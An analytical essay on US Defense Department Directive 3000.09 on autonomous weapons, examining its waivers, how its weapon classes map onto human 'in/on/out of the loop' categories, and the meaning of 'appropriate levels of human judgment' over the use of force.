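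In 2012, a waiver request had to come from all three reviewers and could not cover the legal review. Under the 2023 text, any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review. However, the clause does not apply to a separate part of the directive that still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver therefore probably removes the senior officials' check on the legal review, but not the review itself.

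Some readers saw the revision as encouragement to build more autonomous weapons. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, accepted that the ethical principles made the requirements stricter in one sense, but thought that the clearer process gave developers a road map to approval. He noted that the phrase "provide sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. In one of those places, it replaces the 2012 wording that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. No test can ensure that, so the new wording is more realistic, but it also sets a lower standard. However, the flow chart that Klare saw as part of the road map includes a box that reads "Do not develop or field the system".

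### Why the directive is not a ban

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states near the beginning that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

The policy section of the 2012 directive lists what weapons of each class "may be used" for, and the next paragraph sets out how to get approval for any other use. The conditions for approval do not include a human selecting each target, so an unsupervised weapon that kills people could in principle be approved. Readers who stop at the list can easily conclude, mistakenly, that every other use is forbidden.

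Officials' statements about current practice can also sound like rules. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The directive does not require this. The same report describes targeting doctrine from April 2026, which suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

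Outsiders have little evidence of whether the review ever approves a weapon, and a review that never did would work like a ban. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the US had developed lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, but had said that it might be compelled to if its competitors did. Congress now requires the department to report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of waivers and of changes to the directive.

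The department may already have changed the directive again. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the secretary of defense is now also known, 90 days to issue an updated directive, with a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks that a rapid rewrite posed to American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

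## Matching the directive's classes to the loop categories

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic matched their terms to the Pentagon's in the "Terminology" section of their April 2013 review of the directive. They paired human-in-the-loop weapons with semi-autonomous ones, human-on-the-loop weapons with human-supervised autonomous ones, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons with autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch qualified the third pair, noting that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers human-supervised weapons.

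The review paired the directive's classes with the loop categories to show readers which parts of the directive concerned the weapons that Human Rights Watch wanted to ban, and a rough match was enough for that. Others have since used the pairs to sort weapons and to describe what US policy requires, and the differences between the classes and the categories matter more for those purposes.

The Congressional Research Service observes that the directive's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The same is true of the loop categories, which is why the two sets of terms line up. So a crude weapon can have a human out of the loop while a very advanced one waits for an operator's command.

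### Where the pairs come apart

The loop scheme has three separate categories, whereas the directive's supervised weapons are a subset of its autonomous ones. Under the directive, the US Navy already has autonomous weapons, because the Phalanx can fire by itself while sailors supervise it. Human Rights Watch would say the Navy has none, because the group counts only "fully autonomous" weapons and thought that none existed yet.

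Despite its own caveat, Human Rights Watch blurred this difference later in the review. One paragraph of the directive limits ordinary approval of autonomous weapons to those that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Human Rights Watch presented this as a rule about "fully autonomous" weapons, but a supervised weapon that falls outside the exception for local defence also needs senior review. Supervision therefore matters less in the directive than the pairing suggests, because it exempts a weapon from senior review only if the weapon is also used for local defence.

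The definitions in the first pair differ more subtly. A human-in-the-loop weapon acts "only with a human command", whereas a semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that a human operator has selected. In an ordinary drone strike, the crew selects the target and gives the command. But a person can also select a target, launch a missile at it and then have no further say. A person can also give a command without selecting a particular target, for instance by sending a munition to search an area for radars.

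Human Rights Watch did not say whether an order to launch counts as the command. Some people think it does not. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), a law journal article by a US Army lawyer, cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, who regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. On that view, many ordinary missiles have no human in the loop after launch.

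The review also slightly misstates the semi-autonomous class. The US Department of Defense wrote of "individual targets or specific target groups", which Human Rights Watch paraphrased as specific targets or "types of targets". A type, such as "enemy radars", is much broader than a group, and the department ruled out this looser reading in 2023.

The middle pair matches only if both sides mean the same thing by supervision. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as "fully autonomous" rather than "on the loop" if the supervision is too limited to count, judging by whether the operator could override the decision to fire. The directive requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that gives its operator half a second to intervene may fire its first burst before anyone reacts. If the operator can stop the second burst and the first one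 did little harm, the department could call the gun supervised while Human Rights Watch called it fully autonomous. If the first burst could bring down an airliner, the gun would probably not count as supervised under either test.

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz took the more lenient view of supervision in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They conceded that people supervising an air defence system may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, but still counted these people as "on the loop" because they can shut the system down afterwards. Shutting it down guards against repeated mistakes but does not protect the victims of the first.

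The schemes also differ in scope. Human Rights Watch's categories are for unmanned "robotic weapons", including those that a person operates entirely by remote control. The directive also covers crewed platforms but excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. The human-in-the-loop category therefore includes weapons with too little autonomy for the directive to cover.

### Six cases in both schemes

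The table applies the directive's 2012 definitions to five weapons, one of them in two modes. The directive does not bind South Korea or Israel, so the entries for their weapons show how the Pentagon would have classed those weapons if they had been American.

| Weapon | Loop category | Directive's class | Do the schemes agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone firing a laser-guided missile | In: the crew commands each shot | Semi-autonomous at most; the missile itself is outside the directive | Partly |
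| Missile that locks on after launch | In, if the launch order counts as the command; otherwise out | Semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make the chosen target the likely one | Only if the launch order counts |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | On, or in effect out if the crew cannot override it in time | Autonomous, and supervised if the crew can stop it before unacceptable damage | Mostly, but not on the word "autonomous" |
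| Korean sentry robot, firing on command | In: a soldier decides whether to fire | Semi-autonomous: the robot only finds people and alerts the soldier | Yes |
| Korean sentry robot, reported automatic mode | On, if soldiers can really override it; otherwise out | Autonomous, and supervised if soldiers can stop it in time | On the class, but not on what should follow |
| Harpy | Out: it finds and attacks a radar by itself | Autonomous and unsupervised | Yes, but Human Rights Watch placed it differently |

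**The armed drone.** Human Rights Watch used drones as its example of a weapon that is both in the loop and semi-autonomous. "In the loop" is clearly right, but whether "semi-autonomous" fits depends on what the drone's software does. When a Predator crew finds a truck, decides to attack it and holds a laser on it until the missile arrives, people have done nearly all the targeting. The US Department of Defense gave laser-guided munitions as an example of what the directive does not cover. The directive might still cover the aircraft, since an armed drone can carry software that finds possible targets and points them out to the crew. Even so, "semi-autonomous" can make such a drone sound more independent than it is. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that drones have relatively little automation and that a person controls any use of their weapons.

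Weapons that steer themselves onto a target are much older than the argument about robots. Scharre and Horowitz start with the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the sound of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew had to find a ship before it was worth firing a Wren. They count the Wren and its successors as weapons with a human in the loop because the crew has decided which ship to sink.

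A modern fighter pilot may know less about the target than the submarine crew did. When the enemy aircraft is beyond visual range, the pilot relies on a computer to report the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself. A missile that locks on after launch carries no data about that aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and looks for something that meets its parameters, and the pilot cannot call it back. Scharre and Horowitz accept that the missile is "autonomous" in that sense. They still count the pilot as in the loop because the pilot chose the target and timed and aimed the shot so that nothing else should be in the seeker's view.

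This is hard to reconcile with a more general definition earlier in the same paper. There, a machine with a human in the loop performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. A machine with a human out of the loop performs the function by itself, and nobody can intervene. A fire-and-forget missile on its final approach fits the second description. The paper classifies the weapon as a whole differently, based only on who chose the target. Under that approach, steering would be a separate function, much as an autonomous car can drive itself to a destination that a passenger picked.

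Classifying the missile as "human in the loop" is defensible, but the phrase suggests a person who can still intervene, when here it means that a person made a decision earlier. The directive's term "semi-autonomous" is less likely to mislead because it does not suggest that anyone is still involved after launch.

The result also depends partly on Scharre and Horowitz's starting assumption that autonomous weapons, however defined, mostly did not exist yet. They reasoned that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was therefore "almost certainly wrong". Some critics argued that a missile's seeker does select its target. Scharre and Horowitz replied that autonomous weapons would then have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate would be needless. But a critic could accept that autonomous weapons are that old and still worry about what better seekers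 will do. A definition that excludes old weapons is convenient for the governments that own them, which makes agreement easier but does not settle whether a seeker selects its target.

**The Harpy.** The Israeli Harpy also homes in on its target, and the sensor and software in such a weapon may be no more sophisticated than those in a guided missile. Scharre and Horowitz nevertheless put it out of the loop, because whoever launches it does not know which radar it will attack. They compare it with HARM, an American missile that also destroys radars:

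- The Harpy has a range of up to 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours.
- HARM has a range of up to 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes.

The Harpy can stay in the air about 36 times as long as the HARM. A HARM launched without a specific target radar would probably hit nothing, so its crew has to choose one first. A Harpy can search a wide area until a radar switches on.

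This test is the most useful in the paper because it depends on how people can use a weapon rather than on labels. But time and distance are matters of degree, and the paper sets no threshold at which a homing missile becomes a searching one. A missile that could search for twenty minutes would fall between its examples. The directive has the same gap, because it sets no limit on how long a seeker may search.

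Human Rights Watch's view that humans still controlled the Harpy's use of force seems to make sense only if the launch counts as the decision. But if a launch order is enough to keep a human in the loop, the in-the-loop category also covers weapons that choose among targets nobody knew were there, which is close to what the organisation wanted to ban. If the order is not enough, the Harpy was already an out-of-the-loop weapon in 2012. The directive separates the Harpy from the homing missile more clearly than the loop wording does, because it classifies weapons by whether a person selected the target.

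The Harpy therefore complicated the claim that fully autonomous weapons lay in the future. Scharre and Horowitz believed in 2015 that it was the only loitering munition (a weapon that flies around waiting for a target) in service, and reported that Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The United States had a similar weapon, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, but retired it in the 1990s.

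Scharre and Horowitz found another exception at sea. An encapsulated torpedo mine waits for a ship to pass, then releases a torpedo that chases it. The PMK-2, in service with Russia and China, was one example. They considered it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine, which places it in the out-of-the-loop category. The directive does not cover mines, so the Pentagon would not have had to put a similar weapon through the directive's review.

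In automatic mode, the Phalanx fits the middle pair, human-supervised and on the loop, fairly well. Scharre and Horowitz list it as human-supervised and note that the crew is aboard the same ship and can physically disable the gun if the software fails. Human Rights Watch avoided the word "autonomous" and called it "automatic", a label neither scheme uses.

In the review, Human Rights Watch compared such automatic defences with the directive's supervised weapons and gave the Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome as examples. Iron Dome does not belong with the other two because, by Human Rights Watch's own account, its operator has to give the command to fire, which makes it in the loop and semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch probably grouped the three because they all shoot at incoming munitions, but that doesn't show what role the operator has.

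If a soldier has to order each shot, the Korean sentry robot falls into matching classes in the two schemes. In its reported automatic mode, however, the robot would select human targets itself. Scharre and Horowitz found that sources disagreed about whether this mode existed, and they left the robot off their list of supervised weapons. They also wrote that supervised weapons target only objects, which would be wrong if the reports of an automatic mode were right.

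Human Rights Watch's proposed ban would not cover the robot's automatic mode if soldiers could supervise it properly. The directive would require senior review of the same robot, because its exception for supervised weapons does not cover those that select humans as targets. The Pentagon was in one respect more cautious about this weapon than the campaigners were, although the review could end in approval.

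The out-of-the-loop category and the directive's autonomous class both depend on what a weapon *can* do. If the robot has both modes, a literal reading of either definition could therefore cover it even on days when a soldier controls every shot.

### The claim that the directive requires a human in the loop

In a press release of 16 April 2013, Human Rights Watch wrote that the directive, at least for the time being, required a person to be "in-the-loop" in any decision to use lethal force. The review makes the same claim and calls it a "basic requirement".

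Under Human Rights Watch's own pairing, this would mean that US forces could use lethal force only with semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive did not require. It allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets in local defence with only ordinary approval, and did not limit them to non-lethal force. For example, a ship's gun in automatic mode can shoot down a piloted aircraft while the crew watches, which counts as a human on the loop under the pairing. For other uses of lethal force, a weapon that selects its own targets could still pass senior review.

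The Human Rights Watch press release acknowledges "significant loopholes" in the directive. It quotes Steve Goose, director of the organisation's arms division, as saying that the policy "clearly leaves the door open" to acquiring and using lethal fully autonomous weapons. A real requirement to keep a human in the loop would have ruled those weapons out. Human Rights Watch reconciled the loopholes with such a requirement by treating the directive as a prohibition with waivers, and called it the world's first moratorium on these weapons. But the directive describes senior review as an approval process, and uses the word "waiver" only for a request to skip most of the review's conditions in cases of urgent military need.

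Another passage in the review is hard to reconcile with the claim. Human Rights Watch complained that the directive's standard of human judgment was ambiguous, and asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet it. That question would be unnecessary if the directive already required a human in the loop.

The timing may explain the wording. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was due to start in London a week later, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator, and Goose said that the policy showed the United States "shares our concern". A campaign for a worldwide ban would benefit if the strongest military power had already accepted the principle. The claim was more accurate about the department's practice than about the directive's text. In 2011 the department had said it expected humans to keep control over lethal force in unmanned systems for the foreseeable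 future, but the directive did not make this a rule.

### How the pairing became standard

Scharre and Horowitz published their paper on 13 February 2015, as governments prepared for a second round of UN talks on autonomous weapons. They wanted to clarify what an autonomous weapon is before people argued about law and ethics. They paired each loop phrase with the corresponding adjective, writing that people "often" referred to such machines in this way, and then used the phrases to organise their whole survey of existing weapons. Scharre had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive, which made the same distinctions without mentioning the loop.

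Scharre and Horowitz specified in each of their three headings that the human is in, on or out of the loop "for selecting and engaging specific targets". People who have since said that a weapon has "a human in the loop" have rarely added that qualification, and without it the phrase could refer to flying, navigation or anything else. Scharre and Horowitz also separated the human role from the complexity of the machine and from the task it performs. A landmine is dangerous and a toaster is not, although both have a human out of the loop once they are switched on.

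Scharre and Horowitz also proposed their own definitions, which fix some faults in the directive's. They defined both main classes by what people intend the weapon to do, so a missile that could hit the wrong ship no longer falls into two classes at once. Their definition of a supervised weapon is less strict than the directive's, because it requires that operators can monitor the weapon and halt it if necessary, but not that they can do so before unacceptable damage occurs.

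They suggested "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons instead. These terms make clear who chooses the target and would have avoided much of the trouble with the homing missile. But the loop phrases were already familiar. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* explained that with a human on the loop, a weapon can fire without approval "but the human can stop future firing". This accurately summarizes Scharre and Horowitz's position, but it is weaker than the 2012 definition in *Losing Humanity*, in which the operator can override the robot's actions.

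On 7 April 2015 CNAS published *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015), a shorter guide for the diplomats at the UN talks. It repeated the three definitions, and its versions do not mention the loop. Kelley Sayler later wrote the Congressional Research Service's briefs on US policy. This may be how the pairing reached Congress, although by then the phrases were common enough that she could have found them in many places.

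By March 2019 the Congressional Research Service was calling semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop" and counting fire-and-forget missiles among them, as Scharre and Horowitz had. It kept this wording in its December 2020 version, which calls supervised weapons "human on the loop". The March 2026 edition matches all three of the directive's classes to loop categories. These briefs are a few pages long and explain the directive to people who may never read it, so their wording probably matters more than that of longer and more careful works.

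The Congressional Research Service's brief omits the 2013 caveat. It quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, labels it "human out of the loop", and then states that the directive "contrasts" these weapons with supervised ones. But the sentence after that definition in the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A member of Congress who relied on the brief would wrongly conclude that the Phalanx in automatic mode is not an autonomous weapon under US policy. The brief also says that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development. That can be true only of unsupervised weapons, because Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 countries that already had supervised ones or were developing them.

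Americans for Responsible Innovation's advocacy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts the Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-class munitions in a single list of weapons that can select and engage targets without a human "pulling the trigger on each shot". This grouping is close to the directive's broad autonomous class, and it supports the group's point that such weapons are decades old. But it omits a distinction that the loop categories capture, between a gun whose crew can switch it off and a munition that nobody is watching.

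DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop to evaluate AI, though he still takes his definitions of the three categories from *Losing Humanity*. He mainly objects that a person's position depends on where somebody draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, because the driver is still steering, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car in front. He finds the same problem in the Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that would take general instructions from a pilot flying nearby. If it broke off its mission to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot, people could reasonably disagree about whether the pilot had been in the loop.

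Whether a homing missile has a human in the loop depends on where the loop starts. It does if the loop starts with the pilot's decision to attack, but not if it starts when the seeker switches on. The directive avoids this argument because its classes depend on who selected the target, but its users still have to decide how specific a person's choice must be to count as selecting a target.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons differently, as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". Readers can apply this description without working out where the loop begins, but it seems to fit the Phalanx in automatic mode, which the organisation had once been careful to call automatic rather than autonomous.

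## Why the Pentagon wrote "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target, but the US Department of Defense also needed to specify how much human involvement weapons of every class should have. It told developers to design the weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 directive does not explain this wording or define any part of it.

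Most explanations of the phrase came years later, when American officials were defending it against critics or correcting colleagues who had misunderstood the policy. These explanations may well be accurate, but documents from 2012 are better evidence of what the drafters thought.

### Evidence from 2012

Paul Scharre, then a civilian policy official at the Pentagon, led the working group that drafted the directive. The text gives some idea of what the group wanted. The requirement concerns a weapon's design, so it applies before anyone uses the weapon. It mentions commanders as well as operators, so the person exercising judgment may be far from the controls. That judgment is over "the use of force", which is broader than the decision to fire one shot. A rule that every weapon must have a human in the loop would have been much more restrictive.

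The people who use the weapons have a separate duty to exercise the judgment that a well-designed weapon makes possible. Garamone reported that the 2023 revision still required anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

According to *A human touch* (Saxon, 2016), a legal study of the standard, the drafters defined autonomous weapons by whether the weapons select and engage targets partly because they wanted to concentrate on lethality, where human judgment and the law of armed conflict both apply. This explains why the directive says little about who steers an aircraft, which was often what the Air Force meant by the loop. It does not explain why the drafters chose the word "judgment".

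The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a report on autonomy in July 2012, four months before the directive. The board favoured autonomy, and the Federation of American Scientists, in its note on the directive, quoted the board's advice to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". But the board advised against the department's practice, in its 2011 roadmap, of sorting systems into fixed levels of autonomy. A machine can navigate by itself while a person makes its other decisions, and the division of work may change during a mission. The board thought fixed levels hid this and drew attention to the computer rather than to how people and computers work together.

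The directive's standard is compatible with this advice, since it refers to "levels" of judgment without providing a scale. This is only circumstantial evidence that the advice influenced the directive, because the working group could easily have reached the same view on its own.

The drafters do not seem to have avoided the word "control". Their definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires that people retain "human control" over the decision to select targets, and elsewhere they warn about unauthorised parties gaining control of a weapon. Campaigners began to promote "meaningful human control" only in 2013, so the drafters cannot have chosen "judgment" to reject that phrase.

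The drafters almost certainly knew the loop phrases, which had appeared in several military plans, so they probably left them out deliberately. However, Scharre used all three in 2015 to organise the weapons survey he wrote with Michael Horowitz. He may have considered them adequate for a survey but too imprecise for a rule.

### Horowitz's explanation

Horowitz, Scharre's co-author, whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive for 2023, gives the clearest explanation. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) pointed out that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive and added, "This omission was intentional." He did not say whose intention he meant. He also wrote that the updated directive requires only human judgment because people use the loop phrase so inconsistently. His article is therefore good evidence of why his office kept the older wording in 2023,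 but only indirect evidence of why Scharre's group had chosen it.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Human in the loop" implies that a person continuously oversees a weapon during an attack.
2. Armed forces already use guided weapons that nobody oversees in this way.
3. A rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore forbid those weapons, or people would have to stretch the phrase until it forbade nothing.
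4. People can exercise judgment earlier, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon.

Horowitz is right about existing weapons, since pilots cannot call back many homing missiles after launch. It is less clear that "human in the loop" implies continuous oversight. Human Rights Watch's definition had required only a human command, and in 2015 Horowitz counted a homing missile as having a human in the loop because a pilot had chosen its target. If the department had used his 2015 definition in the directive, it could have required a human in the loop and kept its homing missiles. The rule would still have excluded the Harpy.

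Such a rule, however, would have banned every weapon that selects its own targets, unless the department made exceptions for ship defences like the Phalanx. The department wanted to be able to approve autonomous weapons after a review, so it would not have wanted even a precise version of the loop phrase. This was probably a more basic objection than the phrase's vagueness.

The judgment standard also risks excluding nothing. Horowitz describes appropriate human judgment as "an informed human decision before the use of force" that ensures accountability and compliance with the law. He also writes that a human always authorises lethal force, approves the mission and sends forces into the field. If that were enough, every weapon would meet the standard, so it can rule something out only if "informed" is a real requirement. A commander who does not know how a weapon behaves, or what is in the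 area it will search, is not in a position to judge the attack they authorise.

### A missile, an aircraft and a tank

Horowitz tests his account on several weapons, starting with the Phalanx, which the US Navy has recently used against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track. Nobody approves each shot, but the operator has the attack in view when deciding to switch modes.

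Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile fired where communications do not work. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which finds its target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He argues that the same is true of the AIM-120, a missile already in service, and that the only difference is the imagined missile's more capable seeker.

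That depends on whether the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft, which Horowitz does not specify. If so, the new missile is a more accurate version of the old one. If the pilot has only sent it to a region where enemy aircraft are likely to be, the missile selects the target, which the pilot used to do. The directive would classify the missile as semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second, even with identical software.

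The Air Force's planned "loyal wingmen", also called collaborative combat aircraft, are a harder case. In the current design, a human pilot flying with them decides whether to use force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into a war zone with authority to find and attack enemy bombers without further human approval. In his view, the commander has provided the human judgment and remains accountable, and testing beforehand has shown that the software recognises the right aircraft.

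A commander could give human pilots the same order, but each pilot would then look at a particular aircraft and decide whether it was a bomber and whether anything had changed since the briefing. In Horowitz's example, the commander still exercises judgment, but software replaces the pilot's. That loss of human judgment may be acceptable over an empty ocean, where bombers are fairly distinctive and few civilians are nearby. Even there, holding the commander accountable would not help them prevent a mistake.

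The last case is an autonomous tank, which Horowitz thinks would be among the hardest of these weapons to build and test because it could meet so many kinds of target and situation. He expects it would need much more human oversight and a narrower mission unless AI improves substantially. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomous weapons easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield. He finds software that recognises ships or aircraft easier to imagine than software that attacks individual people, and software that judges whether a person is a combatant harder still.

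The tank example best shows why the department might want a flexible standard, because the same weapon could need little supervision in a desert and a great deal in a town. But the rule of thumb is Horowitz's and does not appear in the directive, so a reviewer who disagreed with him about the tank could approve it with less oversight and still claim to have applied the standard.

### Who decides what is appropriate

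American diplomats gave a similar explanation at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A US government paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The research service adds that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

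Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called the standard ambiguous in 2013. Ten years later they objected that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level is or who determines it. Human Rights Watch accepted that human judgment is essential for complying with the laws of war, so its complaint was about the missing definition.

The American reply is a good answer to demands for a fixed number of operators per weapon or seconds per decision, since any such number would suit some weapons and not others. It does not explain why the department could not list what a decision-maker should consider, such as how long the weapon will search, how large an area it will cover and whether civilians are there. The 2023 directive goes a little way toward this by requiring limits on time and area, but it does not connect them to the level of judgment.

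The directive is clearer than Human Rights Watch acknowledged about who decides whether a weapon meets the standard, at least for weapons that go to senior review. The officials who approve those weapons must be satisfied that the design meets it. For weapons exempt from that review, the decision is made in the ordinary approval process, usually by the service that wants the weapon. In either case, outsiders rarely see the reasoning.

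The Pentagon and campaigners also disagreed about the word "control". The 2023 revision removed several uses of it, including the warning about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was "for technical accuracy", and that people had asked what control meant and how it differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch preferred "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to carry it out. For example, an operator may correctly judge that an attack should stop but be unable to stop it.

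According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies an unrealistic level of supervision, which many precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. The comparison with unguided weapons is weaker than it sounds, because gunners have a form of control before they fire. They cannot steer an artillery shell in flight, but they know roughly where it will land and that it will not pick another target on the way. The American objection holds if the phrase requires someone to watch the weapon until impact, but supporters of the phrase need not mean that.

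Saxon thought the standard would eventually fail for a different reason. He expected that faster machines and the pressure to gain a military advantage from them would make it "ineffective and irrelevant". He already found it hard to tell semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. His example was a new American anti-ship missile that the United States called semi-autonomous, though it can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

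Speed is less of a threat if, as Horowitz argues, a commander can exercise judgment before the mission starts. But as with Schmitt and Thurnher's preset limits, a commander who decides early knows less about the particular targets. The phrase could therefore remain in use as weapons get faster while requiring less of the people it refers to, which would partly confirm Saxon's prediction.

### The belief that US policy requires a human in the loop

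In 2013 Human Rights Watch wrongly told the public that the directive required a person in the loop for lethal force. Some American officers made the same mistake. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for the think tank CSIS, quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones. In February 2021 Pelini said that existing policy gave the military no authority "to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, said that he drew the line at lethal attacks on people, which needed a human in the decision-making process. He thought this was well within current policy.

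Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong", because the directive contains no such requirement. He found it remarkable that an officer responsible for counter-drone technology believed the policy forbade something that it allowed without senior review.

Pelini's full statement is a little more defensible. He said that a human had to be in the decision cycle "at some point" to authorise the engagement, which is close to Horowitz's claim that a human always authorises force. According to a Pentagon press release from the same month, quoted by DiNapoli, the rules of engagement for small drones required a human in the loop. Rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, can be stricter than the directive. Pelini may therefore have been right about what his colleagues could do in 2021, although he gave the wrong reason.

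According to Horowitz, many people inside the department believed that it had prohibited autonomous weapons, while some campaigners suspected it of stockpiling them. He thinks the belief in a ban slows development because officials fear bureaucratic obstacles that do not exist. He therefore wants the department to tell its officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a human in the loop.

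Some indirect evidence supports this. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through senior review. Three years later, Allen wrote that no organisation in the department had even tried, and took this as proof of how demanding the review was. The lack of attempts could also mean that people like Pelini thought there was nothing to apply for, or that nobody had a weapon ready.

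Officials still use the loop phrases. In 2024 Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, as described in Bloomberg's report for NDTV, calls current practice "human in the loop" because a human initiates actions. It forecasts that AI will initiate them "with human monitoring". The Air Force predicted nearly the same move from "in" to "on" in 2009, but the new doctrine is explicitly about how the armed forces choose what to attack. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

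### The nuclear exception

The United States did adopt the phrase for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Allen had written earlier that year that "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. After the review came out, that was still true of the directive but too broad as a claim about all of the department's policy.

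This loop is larger than the one in *Losing Humanity*. It includes the information that reaches the president as well as the order to fire, so it could rule out a warning system that reports an attack without a person checking the data. It also covers ending a nuclear war, which a definition based on selecting and engaging targets would miss.

Horowitz still finds the wording awkward but thinks it makes sense for nuclear weapons, because they are uniquely destructive and everyone should know that the decision to use them belongs to the highest level of government. Most of the problems he finds elsewhere also don't apply, because the president alone has the authority to use nuclear weapons and the policy states which decisions the loop includes. A missile defence that must respond in seconds has no equivalent to the president's decision.

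In 2024 the White House's framework for AI in national security similarly forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from these steps. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the memorandum on which that framework depended, along with its "associated guidance". This presumably ended the 2024 rule, though not the older commitment in the Nuclear Posture Review. The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it requires a classified annex on sensitive issues.

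### DiNapoli's case for dropping loop tests

DiNapoli, the Army lawyer who found that a person's place in the loop depends on where someone draws it, has three further objections. The first is that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for what the person does. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who understands the situation. He cites a 2023 law article, *Humans in the Loop*, by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, which lists nine roles that people can play in automated decisions. Some people correct errors or take over in an emergency, while others slow the process down, take the blame or keep a job. Any of them would satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop, so the rule would not protect anyone from a bad attack.

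He also thinks the loop draws attention to whoever is operating a machine and away from the people who designed and tested it. His example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, one station could take over the steering from another without the agreement of the crew there. Control moved to a different station by accident, and the ship turned into the tanker's path while the confused crew tried to regain control.

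The McCain's crew was not deciding whether to fire, so the case offers little direct evidence about weapons. But it shows that having several people at the controls is no protection if none of them understands what the machine is doing. The directive addresses this problem better than a loop rule would, because it requires realistic testing and controls that a trained operator can understand.

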